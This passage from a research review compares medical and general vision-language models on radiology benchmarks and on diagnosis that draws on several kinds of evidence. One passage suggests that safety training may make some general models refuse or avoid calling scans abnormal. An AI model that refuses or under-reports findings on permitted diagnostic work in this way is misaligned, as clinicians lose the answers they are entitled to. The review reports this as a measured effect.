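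Only two models beat the fixed report on chest CT, both on scans from the Istanbul collection. In another CT collection, radiologists had recorded the size of 1,852 findings, and one of the two models, NV-Reason-CT, gave a size for 13 of them. Model-written reports on chest X-rays had far fewer errors, and the models built specifically for chest X-rays did best.

### Anatomy and disease on CT and MRI

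Butsanets, Corbière and colleagues (2026) built *RadImageNet-VQA*, a benchmark first released in December 2025 that scores separately the skills that a single average would hide. Experts had already labelled each image in the RadImageNet collection with its modality, body region and disease. The researchers used templates to turn these labels into questions about CT and MRI images of eight body regions with 97 kinds of abnormality. The training set has 750,000 images, and the test set has 1,000 images and 9,000 questions, which ask which body region is shown, whether anything is abnormal, and which abnormality is present.

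The wrong options in the disease questions come from the same body region as the correct answer, so a model cannot rule them out by recognising the anatomy. The table shows zero-shot accuracy for five of the 12 models tested, all of which have since been superseded.

| Model | Body region, four options | Body region, open question | Anything abnormal? | Disease, four options | Disease, open question |
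|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-14B | 89.9% | 56.6% | 74.4% | 47.1% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5 | 89.3% | 44.3% | 27.5% | 41.2% | 15.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.8% | 65.7% | 17.8% | 44.4% | 21.1% |
| MedGemma, 4B | 84.8% | 62.9% | 55.4% | 36.8% | 30.6% |
| Lingshu, 32B | 89.3% | 45.2% | 54.5% | 31.7% | 14.4% |

Given four options, these models chose the right body region 85% to 90% of the time but the right disease at most 47% of the time. When they had to name the disease themselves, MedGemma scored highest, at 30.6%. A language model graded these answers and agreed with human reviewers on 90.6% of a sample, so grading errors cannot explain the low scores.

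The scores for detecting an abnormality are harder to interpret. About 72% of the images are abnormal, so always answering "yes" would score about 72%, and always answering "no" about 28%. InternVL's 74.4% is barely above the first figure, and GPT-5's 27.5% is about equal to the second. Butsanets and colleagues suspect that safety training makes GPT-5 and Gemini less likely to call a scan abnormal. Gemini scored even lower than it would have by always answering "no", perhaps because the scoring software looked for a "yes" or "no" and marked refusals as wrong.

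The paper concludes that broad general training is a stronger foundation than existing medical training, partly because InternVL3.5-14B had the highest overall average, 63.6%. But the published averages seem to contain errors. MedGemma's published average is 51.5%, but its nine scores average 62.3%, which would put it second.

Answering "yes" too readily also raised the general models' scores. The benchmark asks yes-or-no questions about particular diseases. If questions with "yes" as the correct answer are given the same total weight as those with "no", four of the five medical models score between 66% and 68%, while the best of the seven general models scores 62%. The medical models were therefore somewhat better at this task, though none did well.

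When models were given the RadImageNet-VQA questions without the images, their accuracy fell to between 2% and 10% on open questions and to about 25%, the level of guessing, on multiple-choice questions. On the older sets VQA-RAD and SLAKE, models still answered 11.5% to 33% correctly from the text alone, so the RadImageNet-VQA scores are much better evidence of image reading. Butsanets and colleagues ran this check only on models that had not trained on the benchmark. A stricter check would first train a text-only model on the questions, as Asadi and colleagues did with ReXVQA.

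Fine-tuning on the new training set and several other radiology collections raised average accuracy by about 20 points. The tuned models recognised the body region in more than 98% of multiple-choice questions and detected abnormalities with 86% to 88% accuracy, now well above the score from always answering "yes". They were still weakest at naming the disease. The test images come from the same source as most of the training images, so these gains may shrink at another hospital. The benchmark is also simpler than a real examination because it presents one slice at a time and allows only one disease label per image.

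### General-purpose models and radiologists

The leading general-purpose models have improved quickly on hard cases. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) contains 50 difficult cases that specialists chose from several imaging modalities. In September 2025, radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly, trainees 45%, and GPT-5, the best model, 30%. Two months later, CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* reported 51% for Gemini 3.0 Pro on the same cases. The 21-point rise over GPT-5 is substantial, but the 6-point lead over trainees is uncertain because the test has only 50 cases.

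In 2026 the same group, at Ashoka University in India, published a second version with 200 cases and 16 models. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, Gemini 3 Pro was now nearly as accurate as the radiologists. The main score also depends on confidence, so a confident correct answer earns full points, a confident wrong one loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. On this score, radiologists earned 988.7 of 2,000 possible points, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, earned 758.

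Open and specialised medical models did much worse. They tried to answer almost every case and were often wrong, usually with high confidence. On these cases, medical training evidently did not make up for the leading commercial models' greater general ability, or teach the medical models when to decline to answer.

Ordinary exam questions are a weaker test of image reading, because the text can contain most of what a model needs to answer them. On a Japanese radiology board exam in 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 67% from the text alone and 72% with images, according to AuntMinnie's *LLMs perform well on Japanese radiology board exam*.

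Results from autumn 2026 suggest that these models still find reading scans harder than reading reports. *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models* (2026) tested Google's Gemma 4 on the Istanbul CT collection. Its AUC was 0.94 when it received the written reports and 0.73 when it received the scans. MedGemma 1.5, a much smaller model with medical training, scored 0.93 and 0.71. When asked to identify the sequence used for brain MRI volumes, MedGemma answered T1-weighted with contrast for 99.8% of them, and it ranked the sequences no better than chance.

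*The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (2026) covers many tasks, including some that require only recognising how an image was taken. A version of OpenAI's small GPT-6 Luna scored 0.96 at identifying the view in a mammogram and 0.90 at detecting bleeding on head CT, where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.76 for chest CT abnormalities and 0.64 for pancreatic cancer on CT, where the best of the four models tested reached 0.70. Performance therefore varies greatly between tasks within a single modality, so a claim that a model "works on CT" is too vague to be useful.

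### Why better reasoning may not be enough

Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and the Gemini 4 models are stronger than the models in these radiologist comparisons. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested them in November 2026 on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture are not steaming. None of the questions is about radiology, but the errors indicate which general abilities remain unreliable.

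Across 18 models, errors in visual perception caused 73% of wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). The models also repeatedly had trouble with partly hidden objects. The 73% figure depends partly on the test, since 58% of the questions include images and the researchers selected questions that some model had already failed. The share of errors with this cause may be different in radiology.

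Kelly and colleagues also grouped the questions into sets of four close variants and measured how often a model got all four right in four attempts each. On visual questions, GPT-6.2 Astra did this for 90% of the sets, Gemini 4 Carbon for 70% and Claude Fable 5.2 for 62%.

Giving models more time to reason helped much less with images than with mathematics. Reducing Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort lowered its score by 42 points on mathematical and symbolic tasks but only 3 points on visual ones. If the same holds for scans, a model that overlooks a small fracture is unlikely to find it by reasoning longer. X-reasoner's small gains on medical images after training on mathematics are consistent with this.

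### Specialist training or a tuned general model

The argument for general models is that earlier medical training seems to matter little once a model is tuned for the task. After fine-tuning on RadImageNet-VQA, the general model Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored almost the same as Lingshu-7B, which has the same architecture but had earlier medical training. Zhong and colleagues also found that tuned general models often match medical ones. Butsanets and colleagues got better results with the general image encoder SigLIP than with the medical encoder MedSigLIP, and in preliminary tests for MedGPT-oss, ordinary CLIP beat BiomedCLIP and MedSigLIP.

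These comparisons are only weak evidence against medical encoders. The model in Butsanets and colleagues' test was originally trained with SigLIP, so replacing the encoder put MedSigLIP at a disadvantage. When Takeda and Sakai tested the encoders alone with linear classifiers, MedSigLIP beat SigLIP on all eight kinds of image. Medical training may improve an encoder's features without improving the answers of a language model that was not trained to use them.

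The evidence for specialist models is strongest on whole examinations. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (2026) compares Neuro-VL, a model for brain scans, with GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4. Neuro-VL's reports beat those of both models in all four groups of scans, two from the developers' own data and two from public collections. The results on the public collections make it less likely that Neuro-VL won only because it had learned one hospital's practices. GPT-5.4 is no longer OpenAI's best model, so the size of Neuro-VL's lead in late 2026 is unknown.

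Muneer, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models in Biomedical Imaging*, argue for coordinated systems of specialist models instead of one general medical model. They point out that medicine keeps dividing into narrower specialties.

The two positions differ less than they seem to. Qwen caught up with Lingshu only after training on hundreds of thousands of labelled CT and MRI images, so the experiment shows that a separate stage of medical pretraining may be unnecessary, but it does not show that radiology data are unnecessary. On hard single diagnoses, the best commercial models beat open medical ones without any tuning by the user. For full brain MRI reports, the evidence still favours specialist training.

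Tuning can also damage skills that a model already had. Bappy and colleagues used LoRA to adapt BiomedCLIP to retinal photographs and then to OCT. Its score at matching CT images with captions fell by 33 points, and UniMed-CLIP's fell by 23. A hospital that tunes a general model for one kind of scan would need to retest it on every other kind it uses.

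## Combining evidence from several fields about one patient

Some AI systems can solve difficult cases that draw on radiology, pathology and laboratory medicine, but the strongest results come from tests that supplied the scan findings as text. Models do much worse when they have to read the images themselves. MedCLIP cannot combine evidence from several fields, while RadFM can accept such evidence but received little training in combining it.

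### A lung mass and a heart drug

Take an invented patient, a 68-year-old man with a mass in his lung who takes amiodarone for an irregular heartbeat.

| Evidence | What it shows | Why it does not settle the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| New CT scan | A 3 cm mass, unusually bright although he received no contrast agent | Cancer is a common cause of a mass this size |
| CT scan from 18 months ago | Clear lungs | A tumour or a drug reaction could have appeared since |
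| Biopsy slide | Inflammation and "foamy" cells full of fat, but no cancer cells | The needle may have missed a tumour |
| Drug history | Amiodarone for the past year | Most people who take it never develop a lung mass |

Amiodarone can damage the lungs, and it contains iodine, which looks bright on CT. Together, the brightness, the timing and the biopsy slide make a drug reaction a good explanation. Cancer remains possible, so his doctors might order a second biopsy, or change the drug and repeat the scan.

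Each piece of evidence also affects how to interpret the others. Foamy cells are common in people who take amiodarone, including many with no lung damage. In this patient they show that the drug has reached the lung, but not that it caused the mass. A pathologist who did not know about the drug would have to look for another cause.

With suitable training, a model like MedCLIP could match the CT scan to "lung mass" and the slide to "foamy cells". But it only outputs similarities, so it cannot draw a conclusion from these findings. Its score for the CT scan and "amiodarone reaction" would be the same whether or not the patient took amiodarone, because the calculation does not include the drug history. If someone added the history to the text, the score would measure how well the longer text fits the image, not how probable the diagnosis is. Adding up separate scores would not work either,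 since the foamy cells would count equally with or without the drug. A developer could feed MedCLIP's embeddings into another model, but then that model, not MedCLIP, would combine the evidence.

RadFM's format allows a prompt containing both CT scans, the slide and the drug history, and an answer that the mass is new and probably a drug reaction. But little of its training resembled this task. Its X-ray reports apparently came without the earlier scans they mention, and its fine-tuning data included no slides. The questions based on published case reports came closest, since they combine a history with images. RadFM's rescaling of brightness might also hide the sign that the mass contains iodine. In the 3D-RAD test of change over time, RadFM did no better when the prompt included the earlier findings.

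### Histories, key images and whole scans

*A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) measures how much images add to a patient's history. Its 720 cases cover nine branches of radiology. Half are English teaching cases from Eurorad, a public European archive, and 46% of these involve rare diseases. The other half are routine cases from a Chinese hospital, with histories in Chinese, and 9% of these involve rare diseases.

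Ten models from 2024 and 2025 each listed five possible diagnoses, with the most likely first. Two radiologists, who did not know which model had written which list, rated each diagnosis from 0 to 3. Naming the class of disease earned one point, adding its location or its cause earned two, and giving all three earned the full score. The score for the case is

$$\max_i\,(w_i\,s_i)$$

where $s_i$ is the rating of diagnosis $i$ and the weight $w_i$ falls from 1 for the first diagnosis to 0.2 for the fifth. A complete diagnosis in second place therefore scores 2.4, while the right class of disease in first place scores 1.

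Every model averaged below 1.5 on both sets. Adding key images selected by a radiologist raised the scores of all ten models by 20% to 139%. OpenAI's o3 gained the most, rising from 0.48 to 1.14 on the teaching cases. For the routine cases, the researchers also tested whole CT and MRI scans, and the table shows the results for the four commercial models.

| Model | History alone | With key images | With a fifth of the slices | With all slices |
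|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.54 |

All eight models that could process every slice scored 5% to 31% lower with whole scans than with key images, even though whole scans contain more information. With whole scans, Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking did no better than with the patient's history alone. Key images probably help because someone has already found the slices that matter, which is part of the radiologist's work. The format may also have lowered the scores, since the models received the whole scans as compressed video with one fixed brightness setting.

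The gain from key images does not show that the models combined them with the history, since a model that recognised the disease from the image alone would gain just as much. A three-way comparison like Alfattni's would help distinguish these explanations, but this benchmark did not test the models on images alone.

The ranking of the models also depended on the source of the cases. With key images, o3, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length, led GPT-4o by 0.33 on the teaching cases but by 0.02 on the routine ones. The commercial models scored lower on the routine cases, while the score of InternVL3-78B, a Chinese open model, rose from 0.48 to 0.75. Some models' training data may have included the public teaching cases.

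To check whether the Chinese text was lowering the models' scores, the researchers had another language model, DeepSeek-V3, translate the routine histories into English. All ten models then scored lower, nine of them by more than chance would explain, and o3 fell from 0.59 to 0.40. The researchers conclude that Chinese did not lower the scores and suggest that the translation lost information. But lost information could also have hidden an advantage of English. Translations by bilingual doctors would be a fairer test. The result still gives hospitals a reason to try a model on the original records before translating them.

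### Aligning mammograms with biopsy slides

The model in *Bridging radiology and pathology* (2026) processes two of the main kinds of evidence for breast cancer, mammograms and microscope slides. Both pass through the same image encoder, and a separate small adapter adjusts it to each type of image. A contrastive loss then aligns mammograms with slides from the same patient, so nobody has to mark which spot on a mammogram matches which part of a slide.

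The developers also tried to make the model less dependent on its training hospitals. During training, they mixed visual styles from different sources and penalised features whose link to the disease varied between sources. The model can adapt further to a new source during testing. When the developers held out one domain at a time for testing, the AUC averaged 0.90, and the gap between familiar and new domains was 0.03, compared with 0.06 to 0.10 for other methods. This is good evidence that the model can handle differences between institutions.

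The result is much weaker evidence about combining findings from one patient. Among the public test collections, CBIS-DDSM and INbreast contain only mammograms, and BACH and CAMELYON contain only tissue slides, so none links a mammogram to a slide from the same woman. If the developers instead paired images by diagnosis, much as MedCLIP matches X-rays and sentences by label, the model learned that cancer on one type of image corresponds to cancer on the other.

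Even when the paired data come from the same patient, aligning their embeddings differs from reasoning about them. Suppose a mammogram looks very suspicious but the biopsy shows only harmless tissue. Doctors would consider a second biopsy because the needle may have missed the tumour. A contrastive loss pulls the two embeddings together because they belong to the same patient, so it rewards the encoder for discarding the disagreement.

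Alignment could still support reasoning. If matching scan and biopsy images usually have similar embeddings, an unusually large distance between them could warn doctors that the two disagree. A person or another model would then have to work out whether the cause was a missed tumour, a mix-up of samples or a harmless difference. A direct test would check whether the system recommends the right next step for patients whose scans and biopsies disagree.

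### A general model that coordinates specialists

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Specialist Models Still Matter*, propose leaving each type of evidence to a specialist model and the conclusion to a general one. Their system, HetMedAgent, works as follows:

1. A general language model, GPT-4o in the main tests, identifies the question and sends each record to the right specialist model.
2. Each specialist writes its findings. The software calculates a confidence score from the probabilities of the words.
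3. The software measures how much the findings differ and gives each a weight.
4. The general model combines the weighted findings with the patient's history and explains its decision.
5. If the system's overall uncertainty is too high, a clinician reviews the case.

Wang and colleagues tested the system on 613 heart cases from 514 patients. It had to predict the risk of hospital admission within 180 days, the reason for admission and its severity. GPT-4o alone averaged an AUC of 0.671. Adding a specialist for echocardiograms (ultrasound scans of the heart) raised this to 0.752, and adding one for electrocardiograms (ECGs, tracings of the heart's electrical activity) raised it to 0.734. With both, the AUC was 0.798. The combined gain is almost as large as the sum of the two separate gains, which suggests that the specialists supplied mostly different information.

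If GPT-4o alone did not receive the heart records, some of that gain came from having more evidence. MedAgents, the best of ten competing systems, is a fairer comparison because it had the same inputs. It averaged 0.755. HetMedAgent's remaining lead may come partly from specialist models that Wang and colleagues trained for these two kinds of record.

The experiment could not test one of the system's main ideas, which is to give less weight to a specialist that disagrees with the others. If specialist $i$ has confidence $c_i$ and disagreement score $\delta_i$, its weight is

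$$w_i=\frac{c_i(1-\delta_i)}{\sum_j c_j(1-\delta_j)}$$

With only two specialists, each disagrees with the other by the same amount, so $\delta$ cancels out. Confidences of 0.8 and 0.6 give weights of 0.57 and 0.43 whether the findings are similar or very different. Wang and colleagues list tests with more than two specialists as future work.

The system flagged 114 of the 613 cases for a clinician's review, partly on the basis of disagreement. Its F1 score on the unflagged cases was, on average, 1.47 times its score on the flagged ones, so its uncertainty was a useful guide to which cases were hard.

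HetMedAgent's results provide little evidence about reading scans. The echocardiogram specialist worked from written reports, so the ECG was the only image in the main tests. Wang and colleagues also tried the system on chest X-rays from OpenI, where it reached an AUC of 0.820 at separating acute from non-acute cases, against 0.783 for a model built for such data. But that test used only one specialist, so there were no other findings to combine.

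The specialists pass only text to the general model, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge may lose spatial detail. For the patient on amiodarone, a CT specialist might report a 3 cm mass without mentioning its brightness. Even if the general model reasoned well, it would then have no basis for connecting the mass with iodine.

In their review of earlier work, Wang and colleagues write that classifiers built for single tasks, such as screening for diabetic eye disease or detecting an irregular heartbeat, "lack cross-domain reasoning". They are not referring to MedCLIP or RadFM.

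### Models that adapt to the clinical context

*One Patient, Many Contexts* (Li, Reis and colleagues, 2025) focuses on "contextual errors", which are answers that look reasonable but ignore an important fact about the patient or setting. A model would make such an error if it overlooked the amiodarone and called the lung mass "probably cancer".

Li and colleagues propose context-switching as a remedy, in which a model adjusts its reasoning to the specialty, the patient population and the available data while in use, without further training. For example, it might classify a tumour from slides when they are available, and rely more on laboratory results and clinical notes when they are not. They also want models to combine types of data that never appeared together in training, such as ECG tracings and genetic variants.

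Li and colleagues describe systems of specialised agents as one way to combine evidence from several fields about one patient, an approach that overlaps with HetMedAgent. They warn that such systems can fail at the boundaries between components. Their broader proposal also includes a single model that changes how it weighs the evidence, and a writing assistant that adjusts its language for a doctor or a patient.

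The paper sets out a research agenda and does not test a model. Its most ambitious goal is also the hardest to reach with images, because models have transferred poorly to modalities missing from their training. Text is easier to work with, because a language model can relate an ECG finding to a genetic variant if both are described in writing, even if its training never paired the raw data.

### Whole cases in Microsoft's study

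The strongest evidence that AI systems can reason across specialties comes from Microsoft's MAI-DxO. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version in which one language model plays five doctors. One keeps a list of likely diseases, another chooses tests, a third looks for contrary evidence, a fourth limits costs and a fifth checks the work for errors.

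The test used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system started with a summary of a few sentences, then asked questions and ordered medical tests before giving its diagnosis. Another language model, called the gatekeeper, had the full case file and revealed only what the system asked for.

In one published transcript, a woman was short of breath and had thickened tissue around her heart and blood vessels. MAI-DxO first proposed an immune disorder called IgG4-related disease. When a blood test for it came back normal, the system moved a rare blood-cell disorder to the top of its list, then ordered a biopsy, a genetic test and X-rays of the leg bones to check. This is cross-domain reasoning in the strict sense, because a laboratory result changed how the system interpreted the scans and which tissue test it ordered.

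The version of MAI-DxO published in *Science* in October 2026 correctly diagnosed 83% of the complex cases and 80% of a separate set of emergency cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* that doctors scored 36% on the complex cases with textbooks and internet searches, 22% without them, and 47% on the emergency cases. The doctors were generalists, whereas specialists or teams would normally handle the complex cases. Still, the system's lead is too large to dismiss, and its results on the emergency cases make it less likely that it is good only at medical puzzles.

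In the 2025 version, MAI-DxO succeeded without reading raw images. When it asked about a scan, the gatekeeper replied with a written description, such as tissue thickening around the kidneys and aorta. Nori and colleagues name image input as a future improvement. 박's account of the *Science* version describes the same 304 cases and mentions no image input, so the 83% result was probably also based on written findings.

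The gatekeeper may also have made the cases somewhat easier by inventing test results that were missing from the file. It had access to the final diagnosis and made the invented results fit the case. In the transcript, it invented the results of the decisive blood test, the biopsy and the leg X-rays. Doctors reviewed 508 of its replies and found none that gave away the diagnosis, but invented results may still match the textbook picture of a disease more closely than a real patient's would.

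Microsoft is also taking the system to patients, in a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, the Boston hospital that supplied MIMIC-CXR.

### When models have to read the scans

*DDx-TRACE* (2026) gives models the actual images instead of the descriptions used in Microsoft's 2025 version. Its 211 cases, also from Eurorad, involve the brain and nervous system. A model starts with the patient's history and selects one examination at a time. After each one, it updates a list of four possible diagnoses and their probabilities.

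The researchers used 191 of the cases to compare several ways of supplying the evidence. The table shows the average diagnosis score, from 0 to 1, for a group of representative models.

| Evidence supplied | Diagnosis score |
|---|---|
| History alone | 0.26 |
| Images the model asked for | 0.39 |
| All images at once | 0.42 |
| Images in the order doctors preferred | 0.44 |
| Images the model asked for, with experts' written findings | 0.58 |

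Choosing the examinations for the models helped only a little, whereas adding the experts' findings raised the score by 0.19, more than the 0.13 the models gained from the images themselves. Poor image reading is therefore a major obstacle, but it does not explain the whole difference. With the written findings, the models also chose better examinations, requesting 73% of the essential ones instead of 64%. A score of 0.58 also leaves many errors that better image reading alone would not fix. Gemma 4 showed a similar gap between reports and scans on chest CT.

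MedGemma's 27-billion-parameter version, which had medical training, requested 58% of the essential examinations, about as many as Qwen3.5-27B, a general model of the same size. But its diagnosis score was 0.17, compared with 0.30 for Qwen and 0.55 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model tested.

Models sometimes reached a correct diagnosis without gathering enough evidence. In one case, GPT-5.4 Mini earned full marks for diagnosing a malformation of the lower spine without requesting the MRI scans that doctors considered necessary. Gemini 3 Flash did best at combining an acceptable diagnosis with every essential examination, but it achieved this in only 30.9% of cases. It also judged all the models' diagnoses, including its own, so that figure may be slightly too high.
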